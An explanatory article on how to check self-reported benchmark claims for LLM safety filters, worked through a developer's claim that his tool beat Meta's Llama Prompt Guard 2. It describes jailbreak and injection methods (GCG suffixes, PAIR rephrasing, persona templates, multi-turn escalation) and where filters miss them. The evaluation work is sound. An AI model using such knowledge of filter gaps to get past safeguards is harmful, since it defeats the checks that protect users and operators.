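# Can a self-reported result in a post show that a safety filter beats commercial systems?

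## Safety filters and how their performance is measured

A safety filter, or guardrail, is a program that checks the input or output of a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Large companies sell or host filters as commercial systems, which customers usually reach over an API (an interface that lets one program call another). Some companies also publish open-weight filters, which anyone can download and run. Individual developers build filters too, and many claim in a post that theirs catches more attacks than a large company's filter. The number in such a post is meaningful only if readers know what the filter should catch and how the developer counted.

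A filter works alongside the model's alignment, the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker has to get past both. Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* that an operator can change a filter without changing the model. In *SoK*, a survey of filters against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only if the filter lets it through and the model then produces harmful content. They separately report the share of attacks that pass the filter and the share that end in a harmful answer, and the two can differ widely. When Unit 42 switched off the input filters of three cloud platforms and sent 123 attacks, the output filters caught two, one and none. In many cases the model had already refused, so the output filter had nothing to block.

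### Where a filter sits and how it decides

An input filter checks the user's prompt and can block it before the model processes it. An output filter checks the model's answer, so it may catch harmful text whatever trick produced it, but it adds a delay because it has to wait for the answer. Many products use both. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the commercial system Model Armor checks the prompt and the response separately and keeps no memory of the conversation. Wang and colleagues also cover filters that examine the model's internal state while it processes a prompt. These filters require access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model do not have.

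The simplest filters are pattern lists, which contain keywords or search expressions that match known attacks or forbidden content. They take very little computing power to run, and anyone can see why they blocked a text, but they miss attacks and forbidden content whose wording doesn't match the list.

Small trained classifiers generalise better. A developer collects examples, labels each one harmful or harmless, and trains a small neural network to tell them apart. The network then scores each new text. Meta's open-weight Llama Prompt Guard 2 is one such classifier. According to Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the larger version has 86 million parameters and takes about 92 milliseconds on a data-centre chip to process 512 tokens, the most it can read at once (a token is about four characters). A smaller version with 22 million parameters takes about 19 milliseconds. In the example in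 Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a friendly greeting scores 0.001, and a text that tells the model to ignore its instructions and help with something unsafe scores 1.000.

The third method is to use a language model as the judge. *Llama Guard*, a page of documentation from Mozilla.ai, describes how Meta's model of that name does this. The model receives a prompt or an answer together with a list of hazard categories and writes "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories that apply. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open-weight model that reads whatever written policy the developer supplies. The developer can change the policy by editing its text, whereas a trained classifier needs new training because it learns the policy only from labelled examples.

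Judges of this kind are slower and use more computing power, and they are not always more accurate. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might be relevant, and a reasoning model examines only that content. Even so, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches.

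### Three different tasks

Posts about safety filters often conflate three tasks that need different test sets: detecting jailbreaks, detecting prompt injection and moderating harmful content. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that is meant to replace the instructions of its developer or user. Moderation concerns the subject of a text, such as hate, violence or self-harm, whether or not anyone is trying to trick a model.

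Detecting prompt attacks and detecting harmful content are different tasks, and a filter built for one can correctly pass a message that a filter built for the other should flag. *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives the example of a user who tells a bank's chatbot to forget everything earlier, become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. This is a harmless prompt injection. The moderation service that OpenAI's *Moderation* documents should let it through, because the service has thirteen categories of harmful content and none for jailbreaks or injection. If a user instead asks how to shoplift, the request fits OpenAI's category for illicit acts exactly. Llama Prompt Guard 2 should pass that request, because Meta built the filter to flag explicit attempts to override instructions, regardless of whether the content is harmful. A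 test that counted the shoplifting question as a missed attack would therefore wrongly lower the Meta filter's score.

The makers also distinguish jailbreaks from injections differently. Meta uses "prompt injection" only for the manipulation of untrusted data, from users or third parties, in the text the model reads. AWS uses the term for prompts that users write to override the developer's instructions. Microsoft's Prompt Shields classifies attacks by who makes them. "User prompt attacks" come from the user, while "document attacks" are hidden in e-mails, files or web pages that the model reads. Microsoft used to call the first category "jailbreak risk detection", and the output field for it is still labeled "jailbreak". AWS would therefore call the pizza request an injection, while Microsoft's output would probably label it a "jailbreak".

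Some products cover several tasks. AWS includes prompt attacks as a category in its content filters, along with hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct, and customers set each category separately. Google Cloud also separates its detector for injection and jailbreaks from its filter for harmful content. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes Llama Guard 4, the newest of Meta's open-weight judges in the table below, as a filter for unsafe content in inputs and outputs.

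| Filter | How developers get it | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Model Armor | commercial system | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | commercial system | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | commercial system | yes | yes, also in documents | no |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | commercial system, free to use | no | no | yes |
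| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | open-weight | yes | yes | no |
| Llama Guard 4 | open-weight | no | no | yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | open-weight | if the policy covers it | if the policy covers it | if the policy covers it |

### Recall, false positive rate, precision and F1

Every item in a test has one of four outcomes. The filter can flag an attack (a true positive), miss an attack (a false negative), flag a harmless input (a false positive), or pass a harmless input (a true negative). All the usual scores come from counting these outcomes.

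Suppose a developer runs a filter on 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. The filter flags 80 of the attacks and misses 20. It also flags 10 of the harmless prompts and passes the other 90.

- Recall is the share of attacks that the filter flags: 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags: 10 / (10 + 90) = 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks: 80 / (80 + 10) = 88.9%.
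- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.889 × 0.80 / (0.889 + 0.80) = 0.84.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. A filter with perfect precision that caught only one attack in ten would have an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. F1 can be written in counts as twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and both kinds of error, here 160 / (160 + 10 + 20). The 90 harmless prompts that passed are not in that formula, so F1 alone does not measure how often the filter blocks ordinary users.

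Half of the inputs in this set are attacks, a share called the base rate. Recall depends only on the attacks and the false positive rate only on the harmless prompts, so neither changes if the developer adds more attacks or more harmless prompts of the same kind. Precision and F1 depend on both groups and fall when attacks are rarer, as they usually are in real traffic.

### One filter, many scores

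Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the filter blocks. That cut-off is the threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks and blocks more harmless prompts. The same invented filter, on the same 200 prompts, could give these results:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
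| 0.9 | 48 | 1 | 48% | 1% | 98.0% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 80% | 10% | 88.9% | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 20 | 90% | 20% | 81.8% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 55 | 98% | 55% | 64.1% | 0.77 |
| 0 (block everything) | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 0.67 |

Its author could truthfully report a recall of 98%, a precision of 98% or an F1 of 0.86, each from a different row. The last row shows that F1 can mislead. A program that blocks every input gets an F1 of 0.67 on this set, which is higher than the filter's F1 at its strictest cut-off, where it stops almost half the attacks and wrongly blocks one harmless user in a hundred.

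One remedy is to report recall at a fixed false positive rate, as Meta does for Prompt Guard. A summary over all thresholds, such as the area under the curve (AUC), can hide large differences in that recall. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. On Meta's English test, AUC rose only from 0.987 for the first version of Prompt Guard to 0.998 for the second, but recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. The first version evidently gave some harmless prompts very high scores, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also missed most attacks. Meta's test data is private, so nobody outside the company can recompute these results.

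Commercial systems also have thresholds, often with misleading names. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists the strengths none, low, medium and high. "High" is the strictest setting and blocks everything the filter rates as harmful, even with low confidence. In Google Cloud's Model Armor, "high" is the most lenient setting and flags only content the filter rates as almost certainly harmful. OpenAI returns scores along with a verdict. Its example, a frame from a war film, scores 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. A developer with a cut-off of 0.3 would flag both. OpenAI warns that such custom cut-offs may need adjusting as it upgrades the underlying model, so a score from last year may not hold for the same service today.

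Unit 42's tests show this trade-off in real products. In tests finished before March 10, 2025, it set every filter on the three platforms to its strictest level and sent the 123 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. The input filters blocked 65, 112 and 114 of the attacks, a recall of 53%, 91% and 93%. They also blocked 1, 6 and 131 of the harmless prompts. The third platform therefore had the highest recall but the lowest F1, which works out from those counts to 0.62, compared with 0.69 for the first platform and 0.93 for the second. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were mathematics questions. The study is limited as evidence because Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, sells products for protecting AI systems, and because Unit 42 did not name the platforms.

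In *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai, which maintains a software library for running many filters, treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same data version, labelling, measure, method of setting the threshold and test software. It treats an F1 at a threshold of 0.5 separately from an F1 at the best possible threshold. In the invented example above, the same filter scores 0.84 at the first threshold and 0.86 at the second.

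### Why such claims appear in posts

Individuals can now build safety filters. Johnnyagah, in *Prompt Injection Guardrail*, offers a detector on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that started from Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 and needed only 12,858 further examples, from three public data sets and some synthetic text. Test prompts and other filters to compare against are also easy to get. Wang and colleagues built their whole comparison from six existing collections of prompts, and a developer can download Meta's filter or call OpenAI's moderation service for free. The developer can then publish the result in a post, package page or forum thread without review, and has usually also chosen the test set, the threshold and the measure. The Failure Intelligence Engine reached the public this way in May 2026, when its author announced it as better than Llama Prompt Guard 2. Companies publish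 in much the same way, and Meta ranks its own filter above three other makers' detectors in a comparison it ran itself.

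## Writing the claim out so that it can be checked

The first step in checking a claim is to rewrite its headline as one sentence that names the system and its version, the baseline (the system it is compared with) and its version, the task, the data, the metric, the threshold rule, the number of runs and who measured the result. Anything the developer left out will then be easy to spot, and the reader can look for it elsewhere or ask the developer.

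### The claim as Singh first published it

Singh announced his result in May 2026 in *I Beat Meta's LLM Guardrail With No GPU and No Team*. His Failure Intelligence Engine (FIE) is an open-source Python package that sits between an application and its language model. It scans each prompt before the model receives it and can also check the model's answers for errors. Singh built it alone on a laptop after someone broke a small tool of his within ten minutes by telling the model to ignore its instructions. The profile beside his later post, *My 11-Layer LLM Defense Looked Amazing on Benchmarks. Reality Had Other Plans*, describes him as an undergraduate in AI and data science.

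He compared FIE with the larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2 on 282 attack prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that Chao and colleagues published in 2024.

| System | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIE | 98.6% | 8.0% | 97.9% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2-86M | 64.9% | 0.0% | 78.7% |

Singh acknowledged that Meta's false positive rate was lower than his and that the first version of FIE had flagged 34% of harmless prompts. He published a longer version of *I Beat Meta's LLM Guardrail With No GPU and No Team* on CoderLegion, another site for developers, with a passage on what he was not claiming. There he conceded that Meta's lower rate might matter more for a general chatbot, and he told readers to run the benchmark script in his code repository themselves.

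### A form for the claim

Mozilla.ai's registry of filter scores provides a good model for the form. In *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai records its conditions for comparing two scores as six fields:

- The dataset is the collection of prompts in the test.
- The revision is the release of that collection. ToxicChat, for example, exists in two releases, 1123 and 0124, which Mozilla.ai keeps apart.
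- The label mapping defines which of the dataset's labels count as an attack.
- The metric is recall, F1 or another measure.
- The threshold policy is the rule that turned the filter's scores into verdicts.
- The harness is the software that ran the test, or a note that the number comes from a model's documentation.

Two further entries record where the number came from and whether the filter's developer trained it on the test data. In Mozilla.ai's example, a filter from the company deepset scores 0.91 on deepset's own collection of injections. The company had trained the filter on that collection, so the contamination flag is set to true. The example has no field for the filter's version or the number of runs, so a reader should add both. If a score is missing, the registry prints a dash, never a zero. A reader filling in the form for a post should likewise write "not stated" rather than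 guess.

Mozilla.ai's results for Meta's filter, in *Prompt Guard 2*, show why the dataset and metric fields matter. With the same software and the filter's own verdicts, Mozilla.ai measured a recall of 97.3% on a set called Gandalf, an F1 of 0.235 on deepset's injections, and a false positive rate of 3.2% on a third set, NotInject. The revision of all three sets is "unspecified", and the form at least makes that gap visible. Singh's 64.9% and the 97.5% that Meta reports for the same filter can both be correct because they come from different prompts. For the same reason, nobody can rank FIE's 98.6% against Meta's 97.5%.

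### The form filled in for FIE

The post leaves many fields empty, but Singh fills in several of them on the package page for version 1.4.0, *Failure Intelligence Engine (FIE)* (2026).

| Field | Post | Package page, version 1.4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | FIE with 13 layers, version not stated | FIE v1.2 with six layers, offline |
| Baseline and version | Llama Prompt Guard 2-86M | the same, and the 22M version |
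| Task | detecting prompt attacks | detecting three types of jailbreak |
| Attack prompts | 282 from JailbreakBench | 100 GCG, 100 JBC and 82 PAIR |
| Harmless prompts | not stated | 100 from Stanford Alpaca |
| Data revision | not stated | not stated |
| Label mapping | not stated | all 282 count as attacks |
| Metric | recall, false positive rate, F1 | also precision and recall by attack type |
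| Threshold rule | not stated | not stated |
| Test software | script in the repository, according to the longer version | FIE's own scanning function; not stated for the baseline |
| Number of runs | not stated | not stated |
| Measured by | Singh | Singh |
| Contamination | not stated | not stated |

Of the three attack types, GCG appends a string of characters found by an optimisation program, PAIR uses a language model to rephrase a request until it succeeds, and JBC consists of templates that give the target model a persona. Stanford Alpaca is a collection of ordinary instructions.

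Whether FIE beats Prompt Guard depends on the version tested. On the same 282 prompts, FIE v1.1 had a recall of 53.5%, below Prompt Guard's 64.9%. Singh then added a classifier for PAIR attacks, which he had trained on 2,537 examples, and recall rose to 98.6%. His package page lists that figure under v1.2, but *I Built Failure Intelligence Engine*, his post of 7 May, gives identical results under the label "v1.4.1 local package". The later version may have scored the same, or Singh may have carried the older numbers over. Anyone repeating the test needs to know which version to install.

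The number of layers also differs. The 13 layers in the post include a search for similar known attacks and a tracker for attacks spread over several messages. On the package page, both features are part of the server version, while the 98.6% comes from the six layers that run offline. Singh wrote in a post of 13 May that ten of the 13 layers run offline and three run only on the server. That still doesn't match the six he tested.

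A claim about why a filter scores well needs its own evidence. In the longer version of the post, Singh attributes FIE's higher recall to 13 overlapping layers, each of which can catch what another misses. Singh's own published ablation study, a test that removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes, contradicts that explanation. The PAIR classifier alone reached a recall of 96.1%. Removing four of the other five layers together changed nothing, and only the scanner for GCG strings added further detections. The study also casts doubt on the post's statement that the PAIR classifier cut false positives "dramatically". Adding it between v1.1 and v1.2 raised the false positive rate from 2.0% to 8.0%. The version with a 34% false positive rate may have been older still, or Singh may have tested it on other prompts.

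The label mapping also raises the question of whether a prompt has to work to count as an attack. JailbreakBench records whether each prompt had worked against an older model, Vicuna 13B, and 239 of the 282 had. FIE's recall on those 239 is 98.7%, so the choice of labels barely affects its score. Singh also sent every prompt to a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used a third model to judge the answers, which found no successful jailbreaks. When Singh writes that one in three real attacks "gets through" Meta's filter, he means that they pass the filter. According to the judge model, none of them would have produced a harmful answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

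Filling two of the remaining gaps could change the result. Without the threshold rule, readers cannot tell whether a different cut-off would have narrowed the difference in recall. The contamination field was empty until Singh audited his training data and reported, on the package page for version 1.18.0, that 52.5% of JailbreakBench had leaked into that data. The number of runs probably matters less, since a fixed classifier should return the same score for the same prompt each time.

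Meta's claim of 97.5% recall is also incomplete, and it is harder for an outsider to check than Singh's. Meta states its threshold rule and says it built its private benchmark from datasets distinct from its training data, but it doesn't give the benchmark's size or the types of attack in it.

### Recovering the counts

Readers can often work out missing counts from the percentages given. The post gives FIE's recall, F1 and false positive rate, along with the number of attacks, which is enough to calculate the number of false positives and the number of harmless prompts.

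1. Recall gives the number of attacks that FIE flagged. 98.6% of 282 is 278.05, so the count is 278, and FIE missed 4. The neighbouring counts don't fit, since 277 would give 98.2% and 279 would give 98.9%.
2. F1 gives the false positives. Rearranging the count formula for F1 gives FP = 2 × TP / F1 − 2 × TP − FN, where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. With the numbers from the post, that is 556 / 0.979 − 556 − 4 = 7.9. Because 97.9% is a rounded figure, the true value could lie anywhere between about 7.6 and 8.2, and 8 is the only whole number in that range.
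3. The false positive rate gives the number of harmless prompts: 8 / 0.08 = 100. Rounding leaves no other whole number here either.

The package page confirms that there were 100 harmless prompts, and the precision it lists, 97.2%, matches 278 / (278 + 8). The Prompt Guard row alone would not have been enough to work out the size of the harmless set, because a rate of zero is consistent with any number of prompts. The same method turns the results by attack type into counts.

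| Prompts | Total | Flagged by FIE v1.2 | Flagged by Prompt Guard 2-86M | Flagged by Prompt Guard 2-22M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG attacks | 100 | 99 | 56 | 38 |
| JBC attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PAIR attacks | 82 | 79 | 27 | 13 |
| All attacks | 282 | 278 | 183 | 151 |
| Harmless | 100 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

FIE flagged 95 more attacks than the larger Prompt Guard, 52 of them PAIR prompts and 43 of them GCG prompts. Both filters caught every persona template. The false positive rate is based on so few prompts that flagging one more harmless prompt would have raised it from 8% to 9%.

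The totals all agree with one another, so there is no sign that Singh added wrong. The only mismatch is in the smaller Prompt Guard's recall on PAIR attacks, which Singh prints as 15.8% although 13 of 82 rounds to 15.9%. No other count comes close, so he or his software probably cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. A mismatch of a tenth of a point is no reason for suspicion. If no whole number of prompts fits a reported percentage, the developer may have used a different number of prompts from the one in the post, or averaged several runs.

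The method works best on small sets. With 10,000 attacks, ten different counts would round to 98.6%. Extra decimal places help. Mozilla.ai reports its recall on Gandalf as 0.973214, which is 109/112 to six places. The test therefore used 112 prompts or a multiple of 112, unless it used more than 11,000.

With the counts and the package page, the headline "I Beat Meta's LLM Guardrail" becomes a sentence that someone can check:

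> Ayush Singh, who wrote FIE v1.2, tested its six-layer offline version and Llama Prompt Guard 2-86M on 282 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless prompts from Stanford Alpaca. FIE flagged 278 of the jailbreak prompts and 8 of the harmless ones, while Llama Prompt Guard flagged 183 of the jailbreak prompts and none of the harmless ones. The thresholds and the number of runs are unknown.

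### Three claims that need different proof

Someone posting about a filter can claim that a particular input got through, that one filter scored higher than another on a particular set of inputs, or that one filter is better than another. Each claim needs different proof, and the headline is often broader than the test supports.

The claim "this input got through" needs one reproducible example, with the exact input, the filter's version and settings, and its output. For a hosted service, the example also needs a date, because the company can change the service at any time. The attack that led Singh to build FIE left no alert or log entry, and he noticed it only because he happened to be watching. His account may be accurate, but nobody else can verify it. A reproducible example still doesn't show how often a filter fails. In Singh's test, four attacks got past FIE and 99 got past Prompt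 Guard, so a critic could truthfully post an example against either one.

To check the claim "A scored higher than B on this set", readers need the data and both filters' outputs for every prompt. They can then recount the results, look for wrong labels and confirm that both filters received the same inputs, which they can't do from totals alone. Singh writes that both systems processed the same 382 prompts. Both systems are free to download, so other people can generate the outputs again. If they get the same counts, the claim is true, even if the prompts are a poor test of a filter.

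To support the claim "A is better than B", a test needs a fair sample of the attacks and ordinary traffic that the filter will face in use. Singh's headline suggests this claim, but his total depends on the mix of attacks in JailbreakBench. Suppose that 80% of the attacks on some product were persona templates and the rest were split evenly between GCG and PAIR. If recall on each type of attack stayed the same, FIE's overall recall would be 99.5% and Prompt Guard's 88.9%, a gap of about 11 points instead of 34. The product's operator would also have to consider false positives, since a rate of 8% means blocking 800 of every 10,000 harmless messages. Singh argues that a missed attack is worse than a false alarm in security-sensitive uses, which is a reasonable judgement for some products but a poor one for others.

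FIE's own scores also vary widely between test sets. On the package page, Singh reports a recall of 64.0% on 200 prompts he collected himself and 70.6% on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. He gives no Prompt Guard scores for either, so JailbreakBench is the only set on which he compares FIE with Meta's filter. In *My 11-Layer LLM Defense Looked Amazing on Benchmarks. Reality Had Other Plans*, he reports that a later version caught only 14.5% of 200 new attacks he had written to avoid its detection rules.

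### What a win over Prompt Guard 2 would cover

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is an open-weight filter from Meta, so even if every number in Singh's table were correct, the result would not show that FIE beats commercial systems such as Google Cloud's Model Armor, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails or Microsoft's Prompt Shields. Singh didn't test those systems or claim to have tested them. Saying that a student beat "the commercial filters" adds a claim that would need separate tests of each service.

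The "No GPU" in the headline is a separate claim about hardware. Singh writes that Prompt Guard "requires GPU inference", meaning that it needs a graphics processor (GPU) to run. Meta reports Prompt Guard's speed on a GPU but doesn't list one as a requirement, and on the package page Singh writes only that Prompt Guard "requires model inference". FIE's PAIR classifier also needs a model, because it uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. To support the hardware claim, Singh would have to time both filters on the same laptop.

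## Checking the comparison with the commercial system

Singh's comparison of 98.6% with 64.9% is fair only if both filters received the same inputs, were built for the same task and ran at comparable settings. The same conditions apply when the baseline is a commercial system. Readers can check the inputs and the task in the post and the baseline's documentation. Comparable settings require matching false positive rates, and checking that usually means running both filters.

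### Is there a baseline at all?

A score on its own can't show that one filter is better than another. Singh, for example, reports a recall of 70.6% on HarmBench but gives no result for a second filter. Readers can still compare a lone score with those of two trivial programs, one that blocks every input and one that allows every input. Neither program uses the text, so a filter's score is evidence of detection only if it is clearly better than both. Raucle lists both programs alongside real filters in its ranking, raucle-bench, and warns that blocking everything earns a high F1 with a false positive rate of 100%.

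Singh's JailbreakBench test had 282 attacks among 382 inputs, so a filter that blocked every input would have 100% recall, 73.8% precision and an F1 of 84.9%. That is higher than the 78.7% he reports for Llama Prompt Guard 2-86M. Yet Prompt Guard flagged 183 of the attacks without blocking any harmless prompts, and hardly any operator would replace it with a filter that blocks everything. With so many attacks in the set, F1 barely penalises false alarms, so the 19-point gap in F1 between FIE and Prompt Guard is weak evidence of which one is more useful.

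Other published results also look different beside this baseline. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) describe tests of a commercial filter made by their employer, Constellation Network, and report the always-block score themselves. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten downloadable filters on 935 prompts they should block and 510 they should allow, and reported accuracy, the share of correct verdicts. *Prompt Security Leaderboard* ranks ModernGuard, from the company GuardionAI, above three large cloud services.

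The leaderboard doesn't state the number of test prompts, but the share that were attacks can be calculated from the other figures. The ratio of attacks to harmless inputs equals (precision × false positive rate) / ((1 − precision) × recall). For the four filters with results, this gives a share of attacks between 55% and 59%.

| Test | Share of attacks | Score for blocking everything | Reported scores |
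|---|---|---|---|
| FIE on JailbreakBench | 73.8% | F1 84.9% | FIE 97.9%, Prompt Guard 2-86M 78.7% |
| FIE on HarmBench | 61.5% | F1 76.2% | FIE 80.4% |
| Gate AI on 16 benchmarks | about 73% | F1 84.4% | Gate AI 97.4% |
| Young's ten filters | 64.7% | accuracy 64.7% | 38.0% to 85.3% |
| Prompt Security Leaderboard | 55% to 59% | F1 71% to 74% | ModernGuard 86.3%, Microsoft Prompt Shields 43.0% |

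On HarmBench, FIE scores only about four points higher than a program that blocks everything. That program would rank second on the leaderboard, and it is more accurate than seven of Young's ten filters.

Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026) compares Gate AI with Lakera Guard, another commercial system, on two collections of harmless prompts. It gives false positive rates of 2.06% and 1.03% for Gate AI and 12.4% and 17.4% for Lakera. A program that never blocks anything would score 0% on both collections, so these rates mean little without each filter's recall at the same threshold. In the company's preprint, dated a day after the announcement, Gate AI's rates on the same collections come to 2.7% and 1.4% instead.

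### Did the tester run the baseline or copy its numbers?

Singh ran Prompt Guard himself on the same 382 prompts as FIE, which is a strength of his comparison. Goehausen and Sousa ran only Gate AI and took their competitors' scores from papers and from model and dataset documentation.

A copied score depends on the prompts, dataset release, software and settings that someone else chose. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge these differences and put confidence intervals around Gate's scores. Those intervals show how much Gate's result might vary with a different sample of prompts, but they can't correct for a competitor's score that came from a different test.

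The choice of source can decide which filter scores higher. On a collection of attacks called Gandalf, Goehausen and Sousa list a recall of 99.5% for Gate AI and 100.0% for Prompt Guard 2-86M, the latter copied from another source. Mozilla.ai, in *Prompt Guard*, measured 97.3% for Prompt Guard on a set of the same name. Gate AI's recall is therefore below the copied figure but above Mozilla.ai's. The two tests probably used different parts of the collection, since Gate's has 777 prompts and Mozilla.ai's percentage fits a set of 112.

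A developer may have a legal reason for leaving out a commercial system. Young excluded OpenAI's moderation service and Anthropic's classifiers because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. A developer should check the current terms for clauses on both testing a service with attacks and publishing the results. Open-weight filters have licences too. The Llama 4 Community License, which covers Prompt Guard 2, has no clause against publishing test results, but it incorporates a separate acceptable use policy that testers must also follow. If a contract prevented the comparison, the developer can explain that in the post, but must then limit the claim to the filters they tested.

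### What should the baseline detect?

A filter can lose a comparison because the test consists of attacks that its maker didn't train it to catch. Prompt Guard 2, for example, targets only explicit attempts to override instructions. The first version had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because it proved too broad to be useful. Meta's *PromptGuard 2* also limits the filter's scope to explicit jailbreaking techniques and recommends using it alongside other scanners.

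Meta gives DAN prompts, which assign the model a persona without rules, as an example of what its system targets. The JBC templates in JailbreakBench are attacks of this kind, and FIE had no lead on them. PAIR attacks, which account for more than half of FIE's lead, are further from Meta's description. Singh himself describes them in *Failure Intelligence Engine (FIE)* as natural-language attacks that look like normal requests.

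Singh's choice of test is still defensible. Meta also describes Prompt Guard more generally as a jailbreak detector and doesn't explicitly exclude rephrased requests, so a customer might reasonably expect it to catch some of them. The result supports the claim that FIE flags more kinds of jailbreak in this set, but not that FIE is better at detecting the attacks Prompt Guard was designed for.

Singh also prepared the filters differently. FIE had a classifier trained for PAIR attacks, but Singh used Prompt Guard as Meta supplies it, although Meta recommends training it further on prompts from the application where it will be used. A fairer comparison would include a copy of Prompt Guard trained on the same 2,537 examples. The licence allows this, and Johnnyagah's detector shows that an individual can do it.

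Conversations raise a similar problem for commercial systems. The leaderboard's tests include Crescendo attacks, which begin with harmless messages and escalate over several turns. Google Cloud's Model Armor doesn't retain earlier messages, so it could have recognised the escalation only if the testers sent the whole conversation as one text rather than each message separately. The leaderboard's description doesn't specify which they did, so readers can't tell how much of Model Armor's 10.7% recall is due to the filter and how much is due to the way the testers connected it.

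### Version, date, settings and input format

The date of a test matters most for hosted services. Goehausen and Sousa note that their Lakera figures apply only to the versions that earlier papers measured.

Settings can matter as much as the version. Lakera advertises a false positive rate of 0.1% to 0.2%, far below the 12.4% and 17.4% in the papers. According to Constellation Network, the advertised rate comes from Lakera's internal benchmark after tuning for individual customers. Both sets of numbers could be accurate if the higher ones describe an earlier version tested on public data.

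Meta's documentation doesn't recommend a threshold for Prompt Guard 2. The sample code picks whichever of two labels, benign or malicious, the model considers more likely, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Meta reports recall of 97.5% for the larger model and 88.7% for the smaller one, measured at the threshold that produced a 1% false positive rate on Meta's private data, but it doesn't publish that threshold. A developer who runs the sample code is therefore probably not testing the filter at the threshold Meta used.

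Setting names such as "medium" can't replace a measured rate. The leaderboard's testers set every service to "medium to medium-high" sensitivity, although Amazon and Google use "high" for opposite ends of their scales. Testers also have to decide which responses count as detections. In raucle-bench, alerts count as well as blocks, so the same filter could have a lower recall in a test that counted only blocks.

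Filters that use a language model as the judge have another setting, the template, which is the fixed text around the input that tells the model what to assess and how to answer. To test how much the template matters, Young ran five such filters on all 1,445 prompts with seven templates. Six of the templates came from particular filters, and the seventh was a minimal generic one.

| Filter | Accuracy with its own template | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Difference in points |
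|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.2% | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.4% | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 63.2% | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 |

None of the five did best with its own template. Changing the template could also reverse a ranking. LlamaGuard-3-1B was 10.7 points ahead of ShieldGemma-2B with the generic template but 10.2 points behind with the one labelled for Prompt Guard. Young ran each prompt once per template with a little randomness in the answers, so differences of about a point may be chance, but a 20-point swing is far too large to be.

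A developer could therefore weaken the baseline, deliberately or by accident, just by choosing an unsuitable template. The post should include the exact template and use the one that the baseline's maker recommends. A second run with the best template the tester can find would show whether the result depends on this choice.

Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier and takes the text without a template, so this problem doesn't affect Singh's comparison. The filter reads at most 512 tokens, though, which might affect it. Meta advises splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one, but Singh doesn't describe how he handled long prompts. Cutting them short can't have made Prompt Guard miss any persona templates, since it caught them all, but it could have affected the results on other long attacks if the set contained any.

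### How to match false positive rates

Changing the threshold alone can change a filter's recall. Gate AI catches 95.4% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.0% and 98.9% at 4.2%. If a developer tested one filter at the first setting and another at the second, a gap of three or four points in recall could come entirely from the thresholds.

Matching removes this advantage by giving both filters the same allowance of false alarms:

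1. Collect harmless prompts like those that the product receives, and divide them at random into two sets. Neither set should overlap with the data used to train the filters.
2. Choose a false positive rate before looking at any results on attacks. A rate of 1% is common.
3. Run both filters on the first harmless set and sort each filter's scores. If the set has 1,000 prompts and the chosen rate is 1%, place each threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, so that each filter flags ten prompts.
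4. Keep those thresholds fixed and run both filters on the second harmless set. Report the rates they actually reach, which may differ slightly from 1%.
5. Run both filters on the attacks at the same thresholds and compare their recall.

The two thresholds will usually differ, perhaps 0.7 for one filter and 0.02 for the other, which is fine because the filters may use their scales differently. Setting both to 0.5 would leave the false positive rates unmatched, even though it would look fairer.

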